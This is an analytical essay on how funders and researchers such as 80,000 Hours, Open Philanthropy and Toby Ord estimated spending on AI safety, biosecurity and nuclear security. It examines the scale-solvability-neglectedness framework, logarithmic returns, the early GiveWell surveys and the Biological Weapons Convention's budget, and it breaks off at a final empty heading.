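# Published Estimates of How Neglected AI Safety, Biosecurity and Nuclear Security Are, and How They Changed

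## What a neglectedness estimate measures

A neglectedness estimate measures how much money or labour already goes to a problem. Foundations, researchers and careers advisers use these estimates to judge how much good one more dollar or worker would do. Since about 2013 they have published estimates for three dangers that could kill a large part of humanity: advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Many come from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want to do good with their careers, or from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Two estimates for the same field can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because the estimators counted different things.

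Neglectedness is worth estimating because work on a problem tends to have diminishing returns. People usually take the cheap and effective opportunities first, and latecomers get what remains. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* (2026) gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost about $3,000 per life, because organisations such as Gavi, the vaccine fund, have taken up most of the vaccination work. Vaccines are still as effective, but new donors can no longer find an obvious gap to fill.

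### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving developed the framework behind most of these figures, and 80,000 Hours made it quantitative with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group. The EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good cost-effectively, credits the quantitative version to Robert Wiblin, who published it in April 2016 and updated it in October 2019.

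The quantity of interest in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is the good that one extra dollar or year of work does. That is hard to estimate in one go, so the framework has three parts. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Solvability, which other writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets, or more exactly how large a percentage increase one extra dollar makes. Written as ratios, they multiply:

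good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The middle quantities cancel, leaving the left-hand side. The last ratio depends on spending. A $1 million gift is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion a year.

The terms cancel only if solvability is measured in the right units, which it wasn't at first. In early 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative solvability score with the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. That share might be anywhere from 10% to 100% for an easy problem and perhaps 1% for a slow one.

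*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) points out that the product holds by definition, whatever the relation between money and progress. The product by itself therefore can't show whether money goes further in the less crowded field. That conclusion requires an assumption about how solvability changes as funding grows.

### Logarithmic returns

The usual assumption is that each doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. If R is the money already in the field and k is a constant that measures solvability, then

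progress = k · ln(R) + constant

and the progress from one extra dollar is the derivative, k/R. A doubling adds k · ln(2), or about 0.69k, whether it takes the field from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The second doubling costs a thousand times as much. Multiply k/R by the scale of the problem, B, and the value of an extra dollar is kB/R: solvability times scale times neglectedness.

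80,000 Hours still reasons this way. Its 2026 article *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, which places AI risks and engineered pandemics at the top, supposes in a note that AI risk and global health are of similar scale and that AI risk gets 1% of the resources that global health gets. With logarithmic returns, extra work on AI risk is then about 100 times as effective, since k/(0.01R) is 100 times k/R. The note assumes similar scale for the sake of the arithmetic, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI risk is larger in scale and less solvable. In its overall judgement, also "100 times", it tries to balance these differences against general reasons for doubting that problems differ very greatly. One such reason is that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve, so the three factors partly offset one another.

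The k/R rule also applies only to the next dollar. If a field has $10 million, adding another $10 million produces 0.69k of progress, compared with 1.0k at the starting rate. Adding $90 million instead produces 2.3k, compared with 9k. The field then has ten times as much money and an extra dollar does a tenth as much good, though the risk may be as large as before. A neglectedness figure for a fast-growing field therefore goes out of date quickly.

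Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute that returns to a field are roughly logarithmic if it contains many separate problems, their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are on average no more valuable to solve than easy ones, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Under these assumptions, about as many problems cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Solving the second group takes ten times the money and yields about the same benefit, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of spending. He assumed at first that people solve the easiest problems first, but he found similar curves when they choose perfectly and when they work blindly on everything at once. In one blind-choice simulation with 100 problems, the value of an extra unit of resources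 fell to about a quarter of its earlier value as resources went from 200 to 1,000, compared with a fifth under a purely logarithmic curve.

The evidence for logarithmic returns is decent, but it comes from other fields. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt also notes a similar pattern in American drug approvals. Applying the logarithm to catastrophic risks is an extrapolation, because nobody can count the pandemics that a biosecurity budget prevented the way one can count discoveries or drugs.

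The logarithmic curve may also be wrong for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that such a headcount is a good proxy for progress. If returns do follow a square root, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/√R, so a field with 1% of the resources offers 10 times the return, not 100. The most striking neglectedness figures come from new fields, and for those I would treat the factor of 100 as at most a moderately high guess.

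R can mean either this year's spending or all spending to date. 80,000 Hours suggests that the right choice depends on the work. Malaria nets wear out after about two years, so only spending within those two years counts, but for a one-off solution such as a malaria vaccine, all past research spending counts. Total spending can be many times annual spending. By a formula from Cotton-Barratt, a field that spends $100 million a year after steady growth of 25% a year has spent $500 million in total, while one that reached the same budget at 2% a year has spent $5.1 billion. Nearly all published estimates are annual. Cotton-Barratt partly defends this on the grounds that if other funders will continue until they solve the problem anyway, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is annual spending. This defence is weaker when the solution has to arrive by a particular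 date.

His model also helps explain why estimators put so much effort into measuring spending. It expresses solvability as p/ln(y/z), where z is spending to date and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. Because of the logarithm, even a bad guess at y rarely changes the result by more than a factor of about ten, unless the problem is close to impossible. For nuclear fusion, he guessed $5 billion of annual spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its present level. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar. An error of a factor of 100 in the annual spending figure would change this result by the same factor.

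### Total, philanthropic and quality-adjusted spending

Errors of that size are easy to make, because "spending on the problem" has at least three meanings in this literature. Total spending is all the money from governments, companies and donors. Philanthropic spending is the part from foundations and private donors. Quality-adjusted spending is the total after the estimator discounts each part according to its relevance to the risk. In biosecurity, for example, 80,000 Hours gives little weight to work on anthrax, which does not spread from person to person and so could not cause the worst kind of pandemic.

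Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone wants to know how neglected the protection of power grids against severe solar storms is.

| Source of money | Total ($ million a year) | Weight | Quality-adjusted ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 1,500 | 8% | 120 |
| Companies | 480 | 10% | 48 |
| Foundations and private donors | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| All sources | 2,000 | | 184 |

Total spending is $2 billion, philanthropic spending is $20 million, and the quality-adjusted figure is $184 million. For the same field and the same k, the k/R rule makes an extra dollar look 100 times as valuable with the philanthropic figure as with the total, and about 11 times as valuable with the quality-adjusted figure.

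Quality-adjusted spending comes closest to what the theory requires, which is the amount of money that has already used up good opportunities. It is also the hardest figure to check, because it depends on the estimator's judgement of how much government money is relevant. Lowering that share from 8% to 2% cuts the adjusted total from $184 million to $94 million and makes the field look almost twice as neglected. Philanthropic spending is easier to add up, but it is the right R only if donors and governments fund different things, so that government programmes don't use up donors' opportunities.

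Counting only some of the spending on a problem doesn't distort the estimated value of an extra dollar if solvability is defined just as narrowly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by groups that are consciously working on the problem, and leaves out indirect effort, such as general biomedical research that happens to help against ageing. It then lowers solvability to correct for the omission. In the solar-storm case, if every dollar were equally useful, doubling the $20 million from donors would raise total effort by only 1%. Counting only the donors' money therefore raises neglectedness by a factor of 100 and lowers solvability by the same factor, so the value of an extra dollar doesn't change. It is a mistake to combine the small spending figure with the solvability estimate that belongs to the large one. Scale must also match the spending figure, because dividing the harm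 from all pandemics by the money for one narrow kind of prevention compares two different problems.

### The 80,000 Hours scoring scale

80,000 Hours turned these quantities into points for its problem profiles, the pages where it rates individual global problems. Its neglectedness table is headed "Crowdedness Score", though a high score means an uncrowded field.

| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
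|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or less |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

Every two points represent a factor of ten, so adding the scores for scale, solvability and neglectedness is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Where money and staff give different scores, the lower one is used. The worked example for this rule gives $10 billion a score of 4, but according to the table it should be 2. 80,000 Hours also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, which in practice caps most scores at 10.

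80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when its summed score is at least 4 points higher, and considers a lead of 3 or less a close call. The invented solar-storm field scores about 3.4 when total spending is counted and 7.4 when only philanthropic spending is counted, so the choice of what to count can alone produce a 4-point lead.

### Where the logarithmic assumption fails

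The simplest case where low spending is no reason to give is a project whose price is certain and which will eventually be fully funded. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2017 changes gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Each dollar pays for a billionth of the drug, whether earlier funders have given $10 million or $500 million. Solvability rises in proportion to the money already given, which exactly cancels the fall in neglectedness.

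Fixed costs make the k/R rule especially unreliable for very small fields. Suppose researchers need a $50 million laboratory before they can run a single useful experiment, and they have raised $5 million. Under the k/R rule, another $1 million looks very valuable, but if no one else gives, it achieves nothing. The Global Priorities Project analysed a similar case, in which a project requires a predictable amount of work plus a task of unknown difficulty, and concluded that returns near the threshold are "not even approximately logarithmic". 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. Its older framework page expresses more doubt about this, because the first people in a new field also learn whether the field is worth entering.

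Some problems, such as proving a theorem, produce value only when they are solved. The logarithm still partly applies to them if the effort required is uncertain. If that effort could lie anywhere between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, with equal probability for each order of magnitude, then the chance that an extra dollar completes the job is 1/(R · ln(b/a)). This is again k/R, with a smaller k when the uncertainty is wider. Say the rest of the world will spend $100 million and a donor adds $10 million. If the true cost lies between $50 million and $200 million, the gift raises the chance of success by about 7 percentage points; if it lies between $10 million and $10 billion, by about 1.4. finm worries that people make a single best guess at the difficulty, see that their own contribution would just reach it, and credit themselves with the whole value of a solution. Cotton-Barratt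 replied that a single guess can also lead people to undervalue their contribution, when the guess is out of reach and they overlook the chance that the problem is easier than it looks.

A field may also be short of money for a good reason. If well-informed funders have looked and found little worth funding, both R and k are low, and the spending figure alone does not show whether funders rejected the field or overlooked it. 80,000 Hours accepts this point and says that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, for example because the people at risk are not yet born and cannot vote.

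Finally, existing spending can make a problem worse. Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders into prisons to frighten them out of crime, seems to have led them to commit more crime. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that the programme did more than $200 of damage for every dollar spent, which 80,000 Hours considers a little too pessimistic. Counting that money in total spending on youth crime would make the field look more crowded, as if the money had helped. An estimator who weights spending by quality would need to give it a negative weight, because a weight of zero would ignore the harm.

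## The first funder surveys, 2013 to 2015

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, ran a side project that looked for promising causes for very large donors. The project later became Open Philanthropy. Between July 2013 and August 2015, its staff published short surveys of nuclear security, biosecurity and risks from advanced AI, before it had a grant programme in any of these fields. GiveWell called the surveys "shallow investigations". Staff worked on each for a fixed amount of time and stopped even if questions remained. They interviewed three people for the first nuclear survey and four for the biosecurity one. Each survey described who else was working on the problem, and together they contain the earliest spending figures in which one organisation covered all three fields.

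### What GiveWell counted

GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013) reports about $31 million a year in funding from major US foundations. The figure came from Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy that the Hewlett Foundation had hired to add up philanthropic funding for 2010 to 2012. Five funders accounted for about $27 million of it: the MacArthur Foundation ($8.5 million), the Carnegie Corporation ($6.5 million), the Ploughshares Fund ($5 million), Hewlett ($4 million) and the Sloan Foundation ($3 million). Redstone warned that annual budgets are hard to work out because many grants run for several years or pay for several projects. Hewlett made $24.7 million of nuclear grants between 2008 and 2014, or about $3.5 million a year, which is close to Redstone's $4 million estimate.

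The total depends on what counts as nuclear security work. Magraw and Ong (2010), who compiled grant data for an association of peace and security funders, counted $257 million in grants for all peace and security work over 2008 and 2009, or about $130 million a year. Only about $35 million of the 2009 money went to controlling weapons, mostly nuclear ones. But preventing conflict between nuclear powers also lowers the risk of nuclear war, so a broader definition could have made the field look up to four times as crowded. The $31 million also omits the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that spent $14 million in 2012 and gets most of its money from sources other than foundations. GiveWell listed it separately after Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out the omission. Adding it would bring the total to about $45 million, less any overlap.

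The 2015 revision, Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, drew on interviews with 12 people. It still estimated funding at about $30 million a year, although Hewlett was leaving the field and Sloan had already left. The estimate barely changed partly because some figures came from a different source. The revised table lists about $10 million each for MacArthur and Carnegie, round numbers that a Carnegie programme officer gave in conversation. Their total is $5 million higher than in Redstone's figures, which offsets most of the $7 million that Hewlett and Sloan used to give. If the officer rounded up, foundation funding may already have been shrinking.

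For biosecurity, the main figure was an estimate of government spending. GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014) cites researchers at the UPMC Center for Health Security, who estimated that the US federal government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012. Most of this money also served other purposes, such as general disaster preparedness or scientific research. The footnotes to Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, a later copy of the survey, give the exact figures as $5,559.6 million in total and $478.3 million (8.6%) for programmes devoted only to biodefence.

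The $478 million is not adjusted for quality. The researchers sorted programmes by whether they had another purpose, which is a poor guide to whether they would help against the worst pandemics. By their rule, a programme that dealt only with anthrax attacks would count in full, while research on flu vaccines that also served ordinary public health would not count at all.

GiveWell gave no total for philanthropic spending on biosecurity. Sloan had spent $44 million between 2000 and 2010 and then closed its programme, and the Rockefeller Foundation had spent $21 million on disease surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011. GiveWell knew of only one funder with a current biosecurity programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, and estimated from its tax return that it spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011.

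GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists funding for individual organizations but gives no philanthropic total or government figure. Elon Musk had donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that would pass the money on to researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had revenue of $1.24 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, but only part of it was for AI because the institute also studied other risks. The survey gives no budget figures for three other groups, all of them new.

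Ordinary AI research was deliberately left out. Coefficient Giving's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls the cause "highly neglected in important respects" because most work in the large and growing field of AI was not about reducing risks.

According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the Future of Life Institute set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for a first round of grants and had to spread that money evenly over three years. Adding that $2 million a year to the budgets of the two institutes puts dedicated spending on AI risk at a little over $4 million a year. Counting the whole gift in one year would overstate annual spending, at about $12 million.

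| Field and date of survey | Main figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, July 2013 | $31 million a year | Grants from US foundations, 2010 to 2012 | Governments; non-profits with other income, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Biosecurity, January 2014 | $5.6 billion | US federal civilian spending in 2012, including programmes with other aims | Military programmes, other governments, companies; foundations appear separately, without a total |
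| Advanced AI, August 2015 | $10 million gift, plus about $1 million a year at each of two institutes | Donors and groups concerned with the risk | Governments, companies, general AI research, three groups without budget figures |

### How the surveys treated government money

These figures can't be ranked as they stand, because the order depends on whether government money is included. Nuclear security was clearly the most crowded field in philanthropic funding, with $31 million a year compared with a few million each for biosecurity and AI. Adding US government money moves biosecurity from one of the two least crowded fields to possibly the most crowded. On the 80,000 Hours scale, Skoll's $1.5 million would score 9.6 for neglectedness and the federal $5.6 billion would score 2.5.

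In 2013 GiveWell wrote only that the US and several European governments paid for a "sizable amount" of nuclear work that was hard to quantify. The 2015 revision reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, an American agency, had requested $12.6 billion, including $1.9 billion for non-proliferation. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office had $304 million, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had €344 million in 2014. The $12.6 billion is a poor measure of effort against nuclear war, since the agency also maintains America's warheads and provides reactors for its navy. Whether nuclear security or biosecurity received more public money depends on which programmes count, because the non-proliferation budget is about a third of the broad biosecurity figure but four times the narrow one.

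Open Philanthropy mostly compared the fields by philanthropic money. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) estimated that US donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions. He therefore described nuclear weapons as more "crowded" than biosecurity, while noting that the US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity. He considered public and private money separately because governments and donors have different incentives and constraints, and because a donor might influence a much larger amount of government spending.

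The first reason is fairly convincing for nuclear policy. Gary Samore, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, told GiveWell that the US government spent very little on policy development or education about nuclear issues. Foundations mainly funded those two things, so federal spending had probably left them opportunities. In biosecurity, the argument depends on what the donor does. Federal money might leave plenty of room for a donor who lobbies for better oversight of dangerous experiments, but it would leave less for one who funds medical research, because the National Institutes of Health alone accounted for about $1.3 billion of the federal total.

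The second reason runs counter to the usual neglectedness argument. If an extra dollar can redirect a government budget, that dollar is worth more when the budget is larger. For illustration, if $1 million of advocacy moved 0.5% of the $5.6 billion from useless to useful programmes, it would improve the use of $28 million a year.

There are examples of such leverage. Open Philanthropy reported that research funded by Carnegie and MacArthur was generally believed to have played a major part in the passage of the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991. The act paid for the dismantling of 7,514 nuclear warheads, about 15% of the combined US and Russian arsenals at the time. The president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that a small project to remove unsecured nuclear material from Serbia led to a US government programme that spent billions on similar work. These are selected successes, and the second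 was reported by the organisation that ran the project. Open Philanthropy said it knew little about the overall record of nuclear policy research. Leverage alone can't explain a preference for biosecurity over nuclear security, because both fields had large public budgets to influence.

### Room for a new donor

In nuclear policy, the 2015 revision found the largest gaps in work outside the United States and in advocacy within it. Very little foundation money supported policy research based in other countries, but a US donor would find it hard to choose and monitor foreign grantees, and interviewees advised against starting abroad. Other parts of the field seemed well covered. The people GiveWell consulted generally thought a nuclear conflict was most likely in South Asia, but universities, think tanks and unofficial diplomatic meetings already gave the region a lot of attention. Governments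 and the Nuclear Threat Initiative were already working on the security of nuclear materials. The $30 million figure for the whole field does not show these differences.

In biosecurity, GiveWell thought there were probably good opportunities despite the billions in federal spending. Its main evidence was a 2011 report by the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, which graded American preparedness for a global biological crisis and gave an F on five of seven criteria. Those grades don't show that a donor could fix the problems, and GiveWell acknowledged that it lacked a strong sense of what to fund. It guessed that advocacy would have the highest returns, and also listed disease surveillance, broad-spectrum flu vaccines and stronger oversight of dual-use research (legitimate science that someone could also use to cause harm) as options.

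AI offered a more direct test of how much funding a field could use, because the Future of Life Institute had invited researchers to apply for Musk's money. About 300 applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy's staff read first-round applications, attended the final panel meeting, and concluded that adding $1,186,000 to the $6 million available would pay for all the proposals that the panel considered strongest. So only about $7.2 million of proposals met the panel's standard in this round.

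That may understate what good researchers could have used. The organisers told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between rounds. On the other hand, Open Philanthropy thought that some of the projects it funded would have found money elsewhere. Even so, the exercise is better evidence of room for funding than a spending total is, because people who knew the subject had read the proposals that extra money would fund.

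The AI survey also noted that low spending in 2015 might be a weak reason to give that year. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers might do the important work anyway, with a better understanding of the problem. GiveWell replied that the risks might arrive sooner, since many AI researchers in a poll had given a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs within ten years. It added that a serious research field would take years to build.

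### What Open Philanthropy chose to fund

In 2014 Berger ranked biosecurity first, then research on deliberately cooling the climate, then AI if further investigation supported it. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, added a note that he thought AI was considerably more promising than Berger did. The following March, Open Philanthropy (2015) again ranked biosecurity first and made hiring a specialist its highest priority. It placed AI in the next group and said it was unclear how crowded the field was after Musk's donation. It did not include nuclear security among its priorities.

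Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant round. By 2016 AI had become a major priority for the organisation. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the cause stood out "unusually strongly" on importance, neglectedness and tractability. One person would work on it full-time, and he and another senior colleague would give it significant time, though he did not promise a large amount of grants. For biosecurity he hoped to recommend at least $10 million in the coming year. He did not plan to prioritise other catastrophic risks, which left nuclear security without a programme.

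AI rose in the ranking even though Musk's gift had made it less neglected. Expert opinion seems to have mattered more than spending. Berger had been inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who did not seem to see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference and published an open letter calling for work to keep AI safe and beneficial. Prominent researchers signed the letter, and Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update".

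Open Philanthropy's own grants soon made its biosecurity survey out of date. The planned $10 million was more than six times what Skoll had spent in 2011. Some years later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* reported that Open Philanthropy's three largest biosecurity grantees had received $31.5 million over two years, or nearly $16 million a year.

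## Toby Ord's comparison of the Biological Weapons Convention with a restaurant

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The BWC is the 1972 treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its budget was 4,000 times smaller than the $5.6 billion federal total GiveWell had used to describe biosecurity six years earlier. Ord also claimed that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its own technologies do not destroy it. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) quoted both of Ord's claims shortly before the book came out.

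### Where the figures come from

Ord took the $1.4 million from a 2019 budget document by the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, its small secretariat in Geneva. For the restaurant, he used an average running cost of $2.8 million, twice the treaty's budget, and cited a 2018 McDonald's annual report. It is fair to compare running costs with a budget, and the restaurant figure would have to be at least double the true cost for the claim to fail.

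The ice cream figure comes from the market research firm IMARC Group, which estimated the world market at $60 billion in 2018. At that rate the world spends the treaty's annual budget on ice cream about every 12 minutes. But Ord was comparing ice cream with all spending to stop technology from destroying humanity, which is much harder to estimate because someone first has to decide what to count.

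### What counts as preventing destruction

Ord's remarks on climate change suggest how he would decide. He told Times Higher Education that people do a huge amount of work on the climate, but only a fraction of it concerns the worst outcomes, such as warming of 10 degrees. By that standard, most climate spending has little to do with humanity's survival. He was similarly strict about AI, comparing tens of millions of dollars spent on safety with billions spent on making the systems more capable. In the terms used earlier, he was estimating quality-adjusted spending and giving almost no weight to anything not aimed at the worst cases.

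The claim is less certain under a looser definition. The two largest American figures from the early surveys are $5.6 billion for civilian biosecurity and the $12.6 billion that the National Nuclear Security Administration requested. Their sum is $18.2 billion, less than a third of the ice cream market, even though much of the nuclear money maintains warheads. But that sum covers only one country and two fields. Published totals for biosecurity alone range from under $100 million to $130 billion a year, and the highest is more than twice the ice cream market. Ord wrote that we can make the claim "with confidence", but that is justified only under a narrow definition.

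The narrow definition is reasonable if the question is whether anyone is trying to prevent human extinction, because a hospital budget is mostly irrelevant to that. But hospitals, vaccine factories and disease surveillance would save lives in an engineered pandemic even if they were set up for other reasons, so an estimator who leaves them out has to lower solvability to compensate.

The world spends $60 billion a year on ice cream, so it could afford a much larger effort against catastrophic risks if governments wanted one. The size of that market doesn't show what another dollar for biosecurity would achieve.

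### One treaty office and the rest of biosecurity

The BWC's budget pays for meetings of the member states and for the support unit, which by Ord's count had four employees. It reliably measures what countries jointly spend on running the treaty, but it is a poor guide to how crowded biosecurity is. On the 80,000 Hours scale, $1.4 million scores 9.7 for neglectedness, while the American federal total scores 2.5. If returns are logarithmic, anyone who mistook the treaty's budget for the whole field's would value an extra dollar at least several thousand times as highly as someone who counted all the federal money.

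Even the narrow federal figure, $478 million for programmes devoted only to biodefence, is about 340 times the treaty's budget. Open Philanthropy, a private donor, hoped to give $10 million to biosecurity in 2016, about seven times that budget.

Ord presented the treaty as one of several defences. His chapter also discusses public health systems, biotechnology companies and scientists' attempts to regulate themselves. Many companies that make DNA to order, for example, check orders for dangerous sequences, and he reported that this screening covered about 80% of orders. The BWC's accounts don't include the companies' spending on these checks or the money that governments spend at home to comply with the treaty.

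A treaty can also be worth far more than it costs to administer. Ord credited the BWC with symbolising an international taboo on biological weapons and giving countries a standing forum for discussion. If the taboo deters even one government from starting a weapons programme, the benefit is enormous, and it costs the secretariat almost nothing. The size of the budget therefore doesn't show whether the taboo is strong or weak.

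### The chemical and nuclear inspectorates

Other arms control bodies are a more informative comparison for the BWC than a restaurant. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the equivalent ban on chemical weapons, has several hundred staff and spends tens of millions of euros a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than two thousand staff. Its 2014 budget of €344 million was more than 240 times Ord's figure for the BWC, even counting each euro as only one dollar.

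Most of the difference comes from what the organisations do. The OPCW sends inspectors to chemical plants and weapons sites. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, though it also spends money on other work, such as reactor safety and the medical uses of radiation. The BWC has no inspectors, and its members never set up a body to verify compliance. Its support unit works as a secretariat, which needs a smaller budget.

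In his chapter, Ord describes two weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention. Its budget is small, and it has no effective way to check compliance. He argued that the lack of checks had already done serious damage. The Soviet Union kept up a huge biological weapons programme for almost 20 years after signing, with more than a dozen secret laboratories and 9,000 scientists. South Africa and Iraq also broke the treaty. The restaurant comparison leaves out the lack of checks, although it is probably the more important weakness.

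Biological inspections are hard for practical reasons. Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that countries can't ban dangerous pathogens outright, because researchers need them to develop vaccines and treatments. Finding a pathogen in a laboratory therefore doesn't prove a violation. A laboratory can also destroy its biological agents quickly, so even inspectors who arrive at short notice may find nothing.

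There are also political reasons. A draft protocol would have created an inspecting organisation, but countries were still arguing over it in early 2001, and it never came into force. A milder form of the argument returned at the treaty's 2016 review conference and the 2017 members' meeting. According to Hart, in *Biological arms control*, the most divisive issue at both was whether the regular programme of meetings should even mention a legally binding instrument as a goal of negotiations.

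If donors saw the BWC's small budget as an opportunity and increased it tenfold, the treaty could have more staff, more meetings and more help for countries that want to put it into national law. It still would not have an inspectorate, the most valuable thing it lacks, because the main obstacle is that member states would first have to agree to let inspectors in. A donor who wanted to help secure that agreement would have to fund diplomacy, research on verification methods, or advocacy in national capitals. The BWC's budget doesn't show how much people already spend on those.

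### Unpaid dues

The treaty's budget is so small that modest shortfalls can threaten it. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (April 2017) described how member states' unpaid dues were reducing the money available for the treaty's work. The shortfall put at risk the members' meetings and the support unit, which then had three people. The ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, had written to the other members to demand payment. By late April the situation had improved somewhat.

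The episode is better evidence of neglect than the restaurant comparison. The treaty had 179 members at the end of that year, so a $1.4 million budget split equally would cost each about $7,800. The actual shares are unequal, but it is hard to believe that many countries could not afford theirs. Ord's general explanation of why the world neglects such risks fits this case well. Safety from a global catastrophe benefits every country, whoever pays for it, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. Governments also tend to put urgent problems ahead of unlikely ones.

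These reasons do not justify the neglect, which should encourage donors. The lack of an inspectorate may be partly due to the same indifference, but it is also partly due to a real difficulty that has defeated people who tried to create one. The low budget reflects both the indifference, which suggests that extra money would do more good, and the difficulty, which suggests that it would do less.

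The k/R rule is also a poor guide for an office this small. Funding that keeps a three-person unit open might preserve most of what the treaty's administration achieves, while the same amount again might only improve its website.

### The budget after 2020

Ord's figure of $1.4 million is now out of date. *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction to the treaty on a Thai university's website with a membership count from September 2024, gives the annual budget as just over $2.1 million, about 50% more than Ord's figure. American consumer prices rose by a little over a fifth between 2019 and 2024, so the real increase was about a fifth.

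On these figures, the BWC still costs less than a McDonald's, but it no longer costs half as much. Its budget of $2.1 million is three quarters of what Ord's average restaurant cost to run in 2018. The restaurant has presumably become more expensive too. If its costs rose with American consumer prices, by about 25% from 2018 to 2024, it would cost $3.5 million a year, and the treaty's budget would be about 60% of that. Anyone who quotes the earlier budget of $1.4 million should give the year.

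The treaty's membership has grown more slowly than its budget. It had 187 members in September 2024, when an equal split of the budget would have cost each about $11,000 a year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists 190 on a page it stopped updating in April 2026. Three or four extra members make little difference to a budget of this size, which is still far smaller than that of the OPCW or the IAEA.

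### Low spending and the size of the risk

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)*, Thorstad (2023) mostly agrees with Ord about the treaty but disputes the size of the danger. He accepts that the BWC has a "minuscule staff" and no effective means of monitoring or enforcing compliance. Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2100. Thorstad finds almost no argument in Ord's book for a number that high. He also questions how easy it would be to make progress on biological risks, though he makes that case elsewhere.

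Ord and Thorstad disagree, for example, about the Soviet programme. Ord described its thousands of scientists, its lethal accidents and its reported stockpiles of more than 20 tons each of smallpox and plague. Thorstad objects that Ord left out how far the programme fell short. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that, as far as anyone can tell, Soviet scientists never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war or even a battle. The treaty still failed to stop the programme, but if the expert is right, that failure is weaker evidence that a better-funded treaty would have protected humanity from extinction.

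The risk estimate matters far more here than the exact budget. If the value of an extra dollar is kB/R, correcting the budget R from $1.4 million to $2.1 million lowers that value by a third. Thorstad reports that many of the risk estimates by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie are orders of magnitude below those of leading members of effective altruism, the movement to which Ord belongs. If the true risk were a thousandth of Ord's figure, an extra dollar would be worth a thousandth as much for preventing existential catastrophe. It might still be worth spending to prevent ordinary biological attacks, but governments already spend a lot on that separate problem.

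### The wording of the ice cream claim

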